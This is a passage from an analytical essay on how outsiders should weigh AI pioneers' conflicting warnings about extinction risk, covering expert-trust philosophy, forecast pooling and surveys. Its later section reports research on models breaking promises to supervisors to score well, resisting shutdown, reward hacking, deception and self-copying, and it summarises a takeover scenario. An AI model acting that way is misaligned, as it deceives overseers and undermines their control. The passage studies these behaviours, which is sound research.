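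These researchers can be sincere without being typical of the field. Hubinger, Turner, Christiano, Nanda, Irving and Ceron Uribe have all worked on AI safety, a speciality that attracts people who already think the danger is real. *Pacing the Frontier* is better evidence that concern about control extends to the people who make the models more capable, because Pachocki, Zhao and Schulman are among them. The September statements about extinction itself come overwhelmingly from specialists in preventing it. A DeepMind engineer who dismisses the risk had little reason to record a video for Palisade, so sceptics are probably underrepresented.

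## What can an outsider learn when the experts split?

A senator who hears Bengio warn of extinction and Ng dismiss the risk doesn't have time to learn enough computer science to judge between them before the vote. The philosopher Alvin Goldman called this the novice/two-experts problem. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks whether people who can't judge a question themselves can still have good reasons to trust one expert more than another. He compares them to jurors who hear two eyewitnesses contradict each other. The jurors didn't see the crime, but they can find out which witness was there and which has better eyesight.

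### Five kinds of evidence

Goldman lists five things an outsider can look at:

- the arguments that the experts give for their own views and against their rivals'
- agreement from other experts
- appraisals of the experts' competence, including degrees and prizes
- the experts' interests and biases
- their track records

Much of an expert's case is what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that outsiders can't tell whether it is true, but they can still watch how the experts respond to each other. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, the first probably knows more, although a polished debater can fake this. Neither side is clearly ahead here, since LeCun hasn't yet explained how a machine would recognise harm, and Hinton and Bengio haven't yet explained how an AI would kill everyone.

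Counting the experts on each side only helps if they reached their views at least partly independently. A guru with a thousand obedient followers is still only one opinion. Goldman shows this with probabilities. When experts A and B both believe a claim, the odds that it is true should be multiplied by

When experts A and B both believe a claim, their beliefs multiply an outsider's odds that it is true by [P(A believes it | true) ÷ P(A believes it | false)] × [P(B believes it | A does, true) ÷ P(B believes it | A does, false)]. The second ratio measures how much B's belief adds once the outsider knows A's.

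Suppose Hinton is three times as likely to raise the alarm if the danger is real as if it isn't. His warning then triples the odds that it is real. If Bengio is just as reliable and reached his view entirely on his own, the two warnings multiply the odds by nine. If Bengio would have followed Hinton whether or not the danger was real, his warning adds no evidence and the odds only triple. The truth is presumably in between, since the two men have read and commented on each other's work. Goldman allows that someone who hears a colleague's reasons, looks hard for flaws and finds none still adds some evidence.

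LeCun and Ng do rather well on independence, because their arguments differ so much that neither is likely to be copying the other.

### Does skill at building networks carry over?

Goldman treats degrees and prizes as a kind of agreement among experts, because the people who award them have judged that the holder has mastered the field. The Turing Award shows that computer scientists think very highly of Hinton, Bengio and LeCun as builders of neural networks. No comparable prize exists for forecasting what neural networks will do to society.

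Ball goes further and argues that insiders are the less reliable judges. He says most of their predictions have been wrong, and he applies this criticism to optimists too. Demis Hassabis, a Nobel laureate who runs Google DeepMind, has forecast that AI could eliminate all disease in about a decade, which drug developers find hard to take seriously. Senator Bernie Sanders cited Hinton's Nobel Prize when he told *Newsnight* that you'd have to be a "moron" not to listen to the experts. Ball replies that Hinton also makes claims about consciousness that exasperate cognitive scientists.

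Ball gives good reasons not to treat AI researchers as gurus. But "less reliable" is a comparison, and he doesn't show that any other group forecasts AI better. The evidence on expert judgment in general is also discouraging. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, cites studies in which experts judging under uncertainty did little better than novices or chance, and had much the same biases. The team behind the 2023 survey of AI researchers likewise conceded that there are signs "these experts are not accurate forecasters" across the questions it asked. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes this admission and concludes that an expert's guess about extinction is no better than yours.

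That seems too strong, because the pioneers know some parts of the question very well. Marcus makes this kind of distinction about Jacob Coxon, who spent about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic. In his view, Coxon can testify to what people there think, but also said things outside his expertise. All four pioneers can speak with authority about how training shapes a network, but with less authority about the later steps towards extinction.

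They aren't equally prepared for those steps, though. Bengio has worked on the risk full time since 2023, and chairing the International AI Safety Report has required him to keep up with other researchers' findings. Goldman counts knowing the evidence and other people's assessments as part of expertise. LeCun's complaint that Hinton had only thought about the subject for a couple of months was fair in 2023, but it is more than three years out of date. Ng has spent much of his career getting companies to use AI, so he may have the best idea of how slowly organisations change. None of them has special knowledge of how a species might die out.

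### Who stands to gain?

Experts' interests are often the easiest thing for an outsider to check, and they can matter a great deal. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs. Of the reports funded by nonprofit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those funded by drug companies. That gap could arise without anyone lying, because sincere researchers can still be more easily satisfied by a result that suits them.

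LeCun applies this test to others. On predictions that AI will wipe out office jobs, Fortune (2026) quotes his advice "Don't listen to CEOs", because they have a vested interest in making their products sound powerful. LeCun is chairman of AMI Labs, which is trying to replace language models with something better. His opinion that language models aren't very smart also helps sell his company to investors, who would have less reason to pay for an alternative if those models were about to take over the world.

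Ng's businesses depend on enthusiasm for AI. He has run DeepLearning.AI and LandingAI, which sells AI software. His investment firm, AI Fund, would suffer if strict rules made it harder to start an AI company, and it published his Senate statement against such rules on its website.

On the other side, Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, raises money because people think AI is dangerous. It started with $30 million, according to Fortune, and has since attracted far more from governments. Hinton has less at stake financially in warning about AI, but he has a large audience and thinks about how to keep it. When Anthropic brought in philosophers to discuss whether AI deserves moral concern, he said that once you start talking about duties to these alien beings, you lose your listeners, according to 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026).

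Reputation and attachment to a life's work can bias an expert toward either side. Hinton has spent fifty years on neural networks, so he has an obvious reason not to believe that they will kill everyone, and he told the *New York Times* in 2023 that part of him regretted his work. His warning carries some extra weight because it goes against that interest. But someone who regrets his work might also enjoy being known as the person who saw the danger in time. LeCun has argued for years that language models are a dead end, and he would be embarrassed if one of them turned out to be the most dangerous machine ever built.

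Guerrero (2016) asks what outsiders should do when all the experts may be biased, which he suspects is usually the case. They can check whether each expert's opinion came before the interest that might bias it. LeCun published his essay against fear of AI in 2019, long before he founded AMI Labs, and he kept that view after leaving Meta. Ng made his remark about Mars in 2015, before he set up AI Fund. Bengio became alarmed two years before LawZero existed, and Hinton gave up his job at Google to speak. So their present interests can't have created their opinions, although they may make it harder for any of them to back down.

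### Forecasts that have come due

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence an outsider can get, because anybody may later be able to check an answer that only experts can give today. His example is an eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130. Only an astronomer can predict it, but anyone there on the day can look up and see whether it happens.

The three laureates share one impressive success, their early bet on neural networks. LeCun was as right about that as Hinton, so it can't help anyone choose between them. Their more specific forecasts vary more.

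In 2016 Hinton told a conference in Toronto that hospitals should stop training radiologists. He said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than them within five years, though he added that it might take ten. Ten years later, hospitals are still hiring radiologists, and by 2025 the Mayo Clinic had increased its radiology staff by about 55%. By then Hinton had admitted that he spoke too broadly, saying he had meant only the reading of images and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

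Ng made a milder version of the same mistake. In November 2017 he asked on Twitter whether radiologists should worry about their jobs, and announced that his group's system could diagnose pneumonia from chest X-rays better than radiologists could.

LeCun's best-known wrong prediction, by contrast, underestimated AI. In January 2022 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that a system trained only on text, even a "GPT-5000", would never learn that pushing a table also moves the object on it, because that information isn't in any text. Little more than a year later, OpenAI's models were answering such questions correctly. LeCun can reply that describing a push isn't the same as understanding one, but he had said that text didn't contain the information at all.

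In 2023 LeCun also argued mathematically that long answers from language models must go wrong. If each word has a chance *e* of taking the answer off course, an answer of *n* words stays correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With *e* at 1% and *n* at 1,000, that is about 0.00004. The arithmetic is correct, but this holds only if a model never corrects its own mistakes. Reasoning models routinely do, and they generally do better on hard problems when they write more before answering. Despite these failures, LeCun got a major prediction right. In 2016 he said that machines would do most of their learning by predicting parts of raw data, without human labels, which is how companies now train the language models he criticises.

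Bengio was wrong to think better reasoning would need a new design, and he has said so. It is too early to judge most of his later forecasts. He told the Senate forum in 2023 that the best model of 2019 couldn't reliably count to ten, and he expected progress to stay fast, which it has. He has also predicted that major risks from AI would begin to appear in five to ten years, while urging people to prepare in case they came sooner. The summer's hacks might mean that they did, depending on what he meant by "major".

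Hinton was right about deep learning, so Huang is wrong to say that Hinton's predictions have all failed. But Hinton did expect too much of AI in hospitals and too little of it in general. Fortune reports that he later thought human-level AI could arrive within ten years, and that AI agents in particular had developed faster than he expected.

Hinton and Ng overestimated how quickly a working technology would change a profession, which is a reason to doubt Hinton when he moves from what an AI can do to what it will do to the world. LeCun underestimated what language models could learn, so his statements about what they can't do deserve less trust than his reputation would suggest. But both conclusions are based on a handful of famous remarks, and people are more likely to remember the embarrassing ones.

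Track records will never test the extinction estimates themselves very well. If humanity goes extinct, nobody will be left to check the forecasts. Ten safe years would be only weak evidence against Hinton's 10% estimate, since he thinks survival is nine times as likely as extinction. An outsider who began by thinking Hinton and Ng equally credible should by then favour Ng by only about 53 to 47.

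### How peers should treat each other's opinions

Goldman's tests don't clearly favor either side. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic and doubts that outsiders can reliably reach a better justified opinion by assessing the experts. Another approach is to ask how the disagreement should affect the experts themselves. If Hinton should be less sure because LeCun disagrees, an outsider shouldn't be surer than Hinton.

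In this debate, peers are people who are about equally informed and equally able to judge a question. The philosopher David Christensen imagines two friends, equally good at arithmetic, who split a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 each and the other gets $45. Christensen thinks both should become much less confident and treat the two answers as about equally likely. Adam Elga defends a general version of this, the equal weight view. Before doing the sum, you would have said that you and your friend were equally likely to be wrong if you disagreed. It would be odd to then favor your own answer just because it is yours.

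Christensen adds that you have to judge your friend's reliability without using the disputed reasoning. So LeCun can't discount Hinton just because Hinton believes in an AI takeover. But he could dismiss a plainly absurd answer, as you would if your friend said each person's share was larger than the whole bill. Ng more or less puts the warnings in this category when he calls them "science fiction".

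Thomas Kelly objects that the equal weight view leaves out the evidence the two people started with. Suppose that evidence supports a 1% risk. One expert reads it correctly and says 1%, while the other misreads it and says 50%. If they average their estimates, both end up at about 25%, even though the first had the right answer. On Kelly's total evidence view, people should weigh the original evidence together with the fact that a peer disagrees, so the expert who was right should change their estimate less. This is hard to apply, because the expert who was wrong feels just as sure of having read the evidence correctly.

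Elga argues that in a messy dispute people usually disagree about many connected questions, so they may have doubted each other's judgment before the main question came up. Hinton and LeCun disagree about whether language models understand what they say and how far they can plan, so even by Elga's standards LeCun needn't regard Hinton as a peer on extinction. Ng has less reason to discount Hinton's judgment this way, since he sided with Hinton about understanding.

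The problem is different for an outsider, who has no answer to defend. If Goldman's tests can't separate the two sides, the equal weight view suggests giving them the same weight, while Kelly's view suggests also looking at the arguments. Kelly seems right in principle, but his advice mostly helps people who can already follow the arguments, and they need it least.

Hinton does something close to what Elga recommends. In 2024 he said, "I actually think the risk is more than 50 percent", according to *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, an If Anyone Builds It page that accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book about extinction. He explained that he normally gave 10% to 20% to take into account the opinions of people he knew who thought the risk was lower.

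A rough average shows how Hinton might have reached his public estimate. The same page quotes Bengio's 2023 estimate of about a 20% chance of a catastrophic outcome. LeCun has never offered a figure. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), he says any number would be a wild guess but that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". If Hinton counts himself at 50%, Bengio at 20%, and LeCun and Ng at practically zero, the average is 17.5%, which is within his public range. He may not have calculated it this way, and his friends aren't a random sample of experts.

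Kelly would ask whether Hinton's reasons justify the 50%. If they do, he is understating a terrible danger out of modesty, and if they don't, he should lower his private estimate too. Either way, his public figure already takes some account of other people's scepticism, so averaging it with a sceptic's figure, such as Ng's, counts that scepticism twice.

### Combining one in ten with one in ten million

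Suppose an outsider decides to give Hinton and Ng equal weight anyway. The plain average of 10% and one in ten million is about 5%. Many forecasters prefer another method, the geometric mean of the odds. A probability *p* corresponds to odds of *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), so Hinton's 10% is 1/9 and Ng's figure is almost exactly 1/10,000,000. Multiply the two and take the square root:

√(1/9 × 1/10,000,000) ≈ 1/9,500

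The combined risk is about one in 9,500, more than 400 times smaller than the plain average, although both methods weight the two men equally.

The results differ because the methods treat very small numbers differently. In a plain average, a very small number is practically the same as zero, so Ng could change his figure from one in a thousand to one in a trillion and the average would stay at about 5%. The geometric mean works with ratios, so it lands midway between the two estimates on a scale where each step multiplies the odds by ten. With this method, the same change would lower the combined risk from about 1% to about one in three million.

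The better method also depends on why the experts disagree. The plain average makes sense if one of them basically understands the problem, the other doesn't, and you can't tell which is which. There is then a 50% chance that the risk is 10%, so the total can't be much below 5%. The geometric mean makes sense if both are looking at the same evidence and each misreads it by some factor. Each is as likely to be too high as too low, so their errors partly cancel.

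The first description seems closer to this case. Hinton and Ng disagree about whether AI systems will have goals that conflict with ours and whether people can control them, and there isn't an obvious view halfway between theirs that gives one in 9,500. But whoever is most alarmed can easily sway the plain average. Axios reports that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of doom at 99.99%. Adding his estimate to Hinton's and Ng's raises the average from 5% to about 37%. The geometric mean has the opposite weakness, because including Huang's 0% for 2030 would make it zero whatever the other estimates were.

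Neither calculation accounts for the fact that Hinton's 10% covers ten years and Ng's figure covers a hundred. The table shows the results of matching the time periods in different ways. It assumes the same risk in every decade, which neither side's account really supports, but it gives an idea of the scale.

| What goes in | Plain average | Geometric mean of the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Hinton's 10% and Ng's one in ten million, as stated | 5% | 1 in 9,500 |
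| Both for ten years (10% and one in 100 million) | 5% | 1 in 30,000 |
| Both for a century (65% and one in ten million) | 33% | 1 in 2,300 |
| Hinton's private 50% and Ng's figure, as stated | 25% | 1 in 3,200 |

The choice of method and the choice of weights each matter far more than the correction for time. Anyone who gives Hinton's 10% even a 1% chance of being right has to accept a risk of at least one in a thousand, which is 10,000 times Ng's figure of one in ten million. To stay near Ng's figure, an outsider would have to be about 99.9999% sure that Hinton is wrong, and very few people are entitled to be that sure about a disputed question. But the same reasoning would let any crank frighten the public by naming a large enough number, so the weight an estimate gets has to depend on how good the reasons for it are.

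Shendruk would rather not calculate a probability of doom. She calls it a hunch with a percent sign, and says that pooling such figures turns "a bunch of baseless numbers into a single baseless number". Pooling can't add evidence that nobody had. But people who decline to give a number still have to decide what to do, and a government that ignores the risk is acting as if it were small.

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, suggests replacing a single probability with two numbers, one for how far the evidence supports a claim and one for how far the evidence leaves it open. If a die has a star on one side, nothing on two others, and three sides you haven't seen, the chance of rolling a star is at least 1/6 but could be as high as 4/6. A single figure wouldn't show how much of the uncertainty comes from the unseen sides. For extinction, the first number would be very small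 and the second uncomfortably large. A senator would probably learn more from those two numbers than from either 5% or one in 9,500.

According to the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, an estimate can be high for two different reasons. One person may think that nothing can prevent a disaster, and another that people could prevent it but won't bother. Averaging their numbers would hide that the second person is recommending action.

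### Putting the two sides in a room

If the experts' disagreement came from ignorance or misunderstanding, it should shrink when they talk. The Forecasting Research Institute has tested this twice. In its 2022 tournament, 169 people forecast threats to humanity, including specialists and superforecasters, who have unusually good records on ordinary questions about world events. They exchanged arguments for months and could win prizes for persuading others. At the end, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was still about 3% among AI specialists and about 0.4% among superforecasters. The highest median, 4.75%, came from people who study existential risks in general.

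The Forecasting Research Institute then set up a smaller project to find out why. In April and May 2023 it brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. They estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, which is broader than extinction because it includes a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The institute chose the participants because they disagreed strongly, so their estimates don't represent any wider group.

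The sceptics and the worried participants read each other's material and argued for weeks. The typical sceptic spent about 80 hours on this and the typical worried participant about 31. The worried group's median risk estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. The Forecasting Research Institute concluded that neither group had moved substantially towards the other.

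The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers ought to change people's minds. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. By the participants' own estimates, learning the answer would be expected to narrow a gap of roughly 20 percentage points by only about one.

Lack of effort can't explain the disagreement. The two groups differed little about what would happen before 2030, but they disagreed about the longer run and about what to treat as the normal case. The sceptics reasoned from past technologies, most of which changed the world more slowly than enthusiasts expected and gave people time to adapt. The worried group thought that machines more intelligent than people had no useful precedent. Seven years of news can do little to settle which starting point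 is better.

*Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, finds something similar in conversations about AI on Lex Fridman's podcast. It sorts the speakers' premises into definitions, facts, causes and moral values. On existential risk, the two sides differed mainly about causes, especially about whether people design the behaviour of complex systems or it emerges by itself. This resembles LeCun and Bengio's disagreement over where an AI's goals come from.

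The two groups of forecasters differed by a factor of more than 150 about this century, but they nearly agreed on a wider question about the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would have severe effects in that time, such as extinction, a large fall in population or widespread misery. A good part of their dispute must therefore have been about timing, although the wider question also covered outcomes that people would survive.

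The sceptics' general skill at forecasting did not help them much in predicting how fast AI would progress. A follow-up in September 2025 checked the tournament's short-term questions about AI and found that both camps had badly underestimated its progress. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the superforecasters had given a probability of only 9.7% to results on AI tests that actually happened, while the specialists had given about 25%. Ball's claim that insiders are the less reliable judges fails, at least on these questions. But the questions were about test scores, where insiders have the greatest advantage, and someone who is good at predicting those may be no better than anyone else at predicting whether humanity survives.

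## Do the warnings belong with fringe science?

An outsider may never find out whether Hinton or Ng is right about extinction, but it is easier to find out whether Hinton's view is fringe. The argument that it isn't has two premises:

- Nearly all the relevant experts reject a fringe claim.
- Nothing like that share of them rejects the extinction warnings.

If both premises are true, the warnings aren't fringe. The argument is valid, so a critic has to deny one of the premises or, as most in effect do, argue that "not fringe" is a weak endorsement.

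### Testing the premises

The premise about fringe claims is true by definition, unless a critic means something else by "fringe". Gradowski's looser criteria also include absence from peer-reviewed journals and lack of a plausible mechanism, and the warnings do worse on those. Hinton and Bengio have made much of their case in interviews, speeches and blog posts, and neither has explained in detail how AI would kill everyone. But a claim can share some weaknesses with fringe science even if many experts support it.

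Whether the warnings are fringe depends on how many researchers share them, and the evidence for that comes from surveys. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) summarises a successor to AI Impacts' 2023 poll. Researchers polled 1,580 people who had presented papers at big AI conferences in 2024, most of them academics with no company affiliation. Over half gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and 72% wanted safety research to have more priority. Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, is himself worried about extinction, but he is reporting other people's figures. Worried researchers may again have been more likely to reply. Even so, a critic who calls the warnings fringe would have to assume that almost everyone who didn't reply rejects them outright.

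AI researchers aren't the relevant experts on the last step, from AI escaping control to everyone dying, and the surveys don't isolate that step because they combine extinction and disempowerment in one question. A proper count of expert opinion would include specialists in epidemics, food supply and war. The surveys therefore give good grounds to deny that loss of control is a fringe worry, but much weaker grounds to deny that extinction is.

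Neither premise mentions the four pioneers. Their disagreement is only indirect evidence about what the rest of the field thinks.

### What the split is worth by itself

A toy calculation shows how much the split would tell someone who had never seen a survey. All its numbers are invented. Suppose this person thinks the odds are 4 to 1 that an alarming claim is fringe and not an open controversy. Suppose also that 10% of fringe claims divide a field's leaders and that 50% of open controversies do. On learning that the leaders are divided, the person should multiply the odds by 10% ÷ 50%:

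4 × (0.1 ÷ 0.5) = 0.8

The odds fall to 0.8 to 1, so the chance that the claim is fringe drops from 80% to about 44%. That is a big change, but the chance is still close to even.

The selection effect that distorts the list of famous past cases also weakens this result. If newspapers reported every claim that divides a field's leaders but only one in ten of the others, then out of 1,000 fringe claims they would report the 100 that divide the leaders and 90 of the remaining 900. Leaders would therefore be divided over 53% of the fringe claims in the newspapers. The same calculation gives 91% for open controversies. If our outsider got the 4-to-1 odds from reading newspapers, the right multiplier is 53% ÷ 91%, so the odds fall only to about 2.3 to 1 and the claim is still probably fringe.

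The choice of people creates a similar problem. Hinton, Bengio, LeCun and Ng appear in the same articles because they disagree, not because they are a random sample of leading researchers. A journalist could make experts look divided over many fringe claims by pairing a lone eminent supporter with a critic. If this is possible for 30% of fringe claims, the odds fall to 2.4 to 1.

So the split alone doesn't show that the warnings aren't fringe. The surveys do most of that work.

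### "Not grounded on science"

Expert opinion determines whether a claim is fringe, but a popular claim can still be unscientific. Jensen Huang made an objection of this kind on Ezra Klein's *New York Times* podcast on September 23, 2026, when Klein asked him about Hinton's estimate of 10% to 20%. Huang replied that it was "not grounded on science" or on research, and added, "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific." Scribner (2026) reports the exchange in *Enough predictions* and describes the estimate as the chance of societal collapse, while Constantin describes it as the chance that AI wipes out humanity. The estimate is a poor measurement if careful reporters disagree about which outcome it refers to.

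Hinton had already conceded much of this. In August he told CNN that such estimates are a "wild guess", because there isn't enough evidence to calculate precise probabilities. He answered Huang with the comparison to a bus that might crash. A bus company could calculate a 10% risk from the crash records of similar buses, but Hinton has no such records for AI. Still, a passenger who hears that a bus has a serious fault doesn't wait for an exact figure before getting off.

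Huang's own figure of 0% for 2030 is no better grounded. One common method of scoring forecasts gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns 0% to an event that then happens.

Constantin also quotes Hinton as saying that only a few years ago, people thought AI agents going rogue and communicating with one another sounded like science fiction. "And it's all happened," Hinton said. This is a fair answer to Ng, who calls the extinction warnings science fiction. It shows that sounding like science fiction is a poor reason to reject a forecast, although many other things in science fiction haven't happened.

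Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging app Signal, was harsher in 2023. Business Insider quotes her as calling the belief in existential risk a "quasi-religious ideology" that is "unmoored from scientific evidence". She added that big technology companies use it to promote their products. The belief does resemble a creed in some ways. In parts of the AI safety community, giving a high estimate of doom has become a way to show commitment, and months of argument in forecasting tournaments have changed few minds.

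But Hinton and Bengio came to the belief late, after AI did things they hadn't expected. Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, whose 2026 edition, according to Axios, said that today's systems can't cause humanity to lose control. The leader of a sect would be unlikely to endorse that conclusion. Whittaker's description may fit some people who believe in the risk, but it fits these two poorly.

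### Can anyone estimate this risk?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, make the most careful version of the objection. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they consider three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic and argue that all three fail for AI existential risk.

The usual way to estimate a risk is to count similar past cases, as car insurers do. These cases are called a reference class. For extinction from AI, forecasters have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these helps predict whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

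A forecaster can also calculate from a theory, as astronomers do for asteroids. They have seen thousands of small impacts and know roughly how frequency falls as size increases, so they can estimate how often a giant asteroid will hit. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them work out how large an asteroid must be to ruin the world's harvests. No comparable theory exists for AI, where the unknowns include future inventions and the behaviour of governments.

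That leaves personal judgment, which might be good enough if the forecaster had a proven record. Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show why a record wouldn't help. One forecaster knows the true probability of every event. Another knows it too but never goes below 1%, even for one-in-a-million events. With a common scoring method, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure of seeing the first forecaster score better. By the same formula, detecting a forecaster who never goes below 10% would take about 10,000 forecasts, still far more than anyone could make on questions like this one.

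They object to governments using these numbers, but not to forecasting extinction as an academic exercise. They argue that a democracy shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. They want governments to choose policies that help across a range of risk estimates, including a negligible one, and to reject restrictions on AI development.

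Narayanan and Kapoor's case against numerical estimates of extinction risk is convincing, but it applies to both sides. Ng's estimate of one in ten million has no reference class or theory behind it either. They also write that restricting development would probably increase the risk, but a reader commented under their essay that it is hard to see how they can know that if nobody can estimate the risk. The same reader asked whether a policy should also have to help if the risk turns out to be high. A government that does nothing also imposes a controversial belief on people, that the risk is small enough to accept.

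So Huang is right that the 10% figure isn't a scientific result. But the worry behind it may still be scientific, because some of the steps in Hinton's and Bengio's argument can be tested separately.

### What the experiments can test

Bengio attributes the 2026 incidents to reinforcement learning, which he says makes models pursue whatever their training rewarded. During this training a grader, usually an automated program, scores the model's answers. A model that pursues its developers' goals and a model that pursues only a high score will behave identically as long as the grader rewards the right things. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell them apart.

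The researchers, from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, took versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in its training and trained two copies of each on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. The other copy's documents swapped what the grader rewarded and what the leaders wanted. The researchers then gave each copy a programming job that it couldn't finish without a certain tool, and it had to promise a supervisor not to use that tool.

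The late version of o3 broke its promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. More training had made the model's behavior depend much more on what it had learned about the grader.

This was a real test of the idea, because the gap might have stayed the same or shrunk. Its growth was much less clear on some of the other programming tests. The study was limited to one training run and to versions of o3 without safety training, and most of the tasks were short and simple. Training a model on false documents may also change it in unintended ways.

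LeCun could even find the result reassuring, because the model was honest 91% of the time when it thought honesty would be rewarded. Perhaps engineers just need better graders. Højmark and colleagues argue, however, that a model that behaves well to get a good grade has no reason to keep doing so when nobody is grading it. They didn't test whether it would then seek control, and lying to finish a programming job is still very far from killing people.

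*SurvAIval* (2026) measures self-preservation in 15 models. By its definition, a model preserves itself when it tries to stop, put off or undo being shut down, replaced, restricted or retrained, "whatever its reason". Researchers can therefore count such cases without first deciding whether models copy the behaviour from human writing or work it out from their goals. The study also examines whether a model that resists is protecting itself or, like Russell's coffee robot, its task.

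*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that might let an AI escape control. Three members of the team separately rated whether each study measured what it was supposed to measure, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its results would carry over to real use. The team concluded that loss of control is "weakly plausible", which describes the quality and direction of the evidence and can't be converted into a percentage.

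The details are mixed:

| Property | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Strategic deception | Weakly plausible, with the broadest evidence |
| Self-preservation | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking (cheating to get a high score) | Weakly plausible |
| Copying itself without help | Speculative, since the two studies disagree |
| Situational awareness (knowing what it is and when it is in a test) | Weakly implausible |

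None of the 19 studies did well on whether its results would carry over to real use. The review's lead author, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on this risk, so he had no obvious motive to find the evidence weak. But the review covers only systems available up to mid-2025, so it doesn't account for the hacks of summer 2026.

Uuk and colleagues add that realistic evidence about the most dangerous abilities may be impossible to collect responsibly. They are right, because nobody should release a dangerous AI to see what it does. But the argument is awkward, since people could also use it to excuse a lack of evidence for a danger that doesn't exist.

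These researchers sought out tests that could prove them wrong, which pseudoscientists tend to avoid. But their experiments examine whether AI systems acquire bad goals and could resist control, not whether a system that escaped would kill everyone, and it's hard to imagine an experiment that could test that.

### Was the claim fringe before 2023?

A critic might say that the warnings were fringe until two famous deep learning pioneers changed their minds, and that two people changing their minds can't make a fringe claim respectable.

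The claim that AI could cause human extinction predates its fame. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, points out that the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued for it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and that Stephen Hawking warned about it repeatedly. Alexander adds that the heads of the AI companies were giving the same warnings before they had companies, and in some cases before there was an AI industry. That also counts against the theory that they invented the danger to sell their products.

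The claim had low standing in those years. In 2017 MIRI was still listing eminent names to show that the people who worried weren't all cranks, which nobody needs to do for a mainstream view. But in AI Impacts' first poll, in 2016, the median researcher already gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would have an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction. Like Bengio when he read Russell's book, most researchers seem to have ignored the claim rather than rejected it, so "neglected" probably describes it better than "fringe".

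In May 2023 three sceptics, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, wrote in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that extinction risk had gone mainstream that year. They noted that it had appeared in leading publications and a White House strategy document, and that the British prime minister's office had invoked it. These are signs of political attention, but politicians can take up an idea without specialists accepting it.

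Eminent converts can't change a claim's status by themselves, since two people make no visible difference to the share of a field of tens of thousands who accept it. But they can get the claim a hearing. Linus Pauling's reputation helped to get vitamin C tested in three clinical trials, all of which it failed. Hinton and Bengio likewise made it easier for other researchers to study the risk and to admit that they were worried, but whether the warnings hold up will depend on the evidence.

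The converts' influence is also hard to separate from that of GPT-4, which came out just before Hinton went public. Other researchers may have changed their minds for the same reason he did. If so, the claim gained support mainly because AI improved faster than people expected, rather than because of Hinton's fame.

### Different claims, different labels

So far this has treated "the warnings" as one claim, and a single label for all of them would be misleading.

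Marcus wrote his September 10, 2026 essay after Coxon told the television host Anderson Cooper that humanity might not be here in five years. Marcus doesn't believe that machines are trying to take over, or will be any time soon, though he presumes that superintelligence will come eventually. His main objection is that even if a superintelligent machine had the motive to take over, someone would still have to explain how that leads to the complete annihilation of the species. He has "never, ever seen" anyone on the worried side explain this with sophistication, and he thinks they know nothing about how war works.

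This objection applies as much to 2060 as to 2030. But it is slightly unfair to say that nobody has tried to answer it, because *AI 2027*, a scenario that Alexander helped to write, tells the sort of concrete story Ng asked for. In it, an AI releases quiet-spreading biological weapons in major cities in mid-2030, triggers them with a chemical spray and hunts down the survivors with drones. However, a detailed story isn't necessarily likely, and each added detail makes it less so.

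Marcus's title denies that AI is "going to" kill everyone by 2030, but hardly anyone in this debate has predicted that it will. Coxon wrote that it *could*. Hubinger puts the chance at over 10% within a decade, and Hinton usually puts it at 10% to 20% over the coming decades, so neither is saying that extinction by 2030 is likely. According to Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Alexander has put the chance of extinction at between one in five and one in three, without a date, so even he, a co-author of the scenario with the drones, thinks survival is more likely.

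| Claim | Reasonable label |
|---|---|
| AI could in principle cause human extinction | A possibility that all four pioneers allow, though some think it negligible |
| AI systems may permanently escape human control | Open controversy |
| The chance of extinction is large enough to act on | Open controversy among AI researchers, with the last step largely unexamined |
| AI will probably kill everyone by 2030 | Very likely fringe |

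The last label is a guess, because the surveys don't ask about that exact claim. The others follow from how researchers answered.

People on both sides gain from blurring these claims. An alarmed campaigner can cite a survey in which researchers gave a 10% chance of something terrible, then talk as if those researchers expected to die within five years. A sceptic can refute the prediction about 2030 and leave readers thinking the whole subject is silly.

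### Where else the claim might belong

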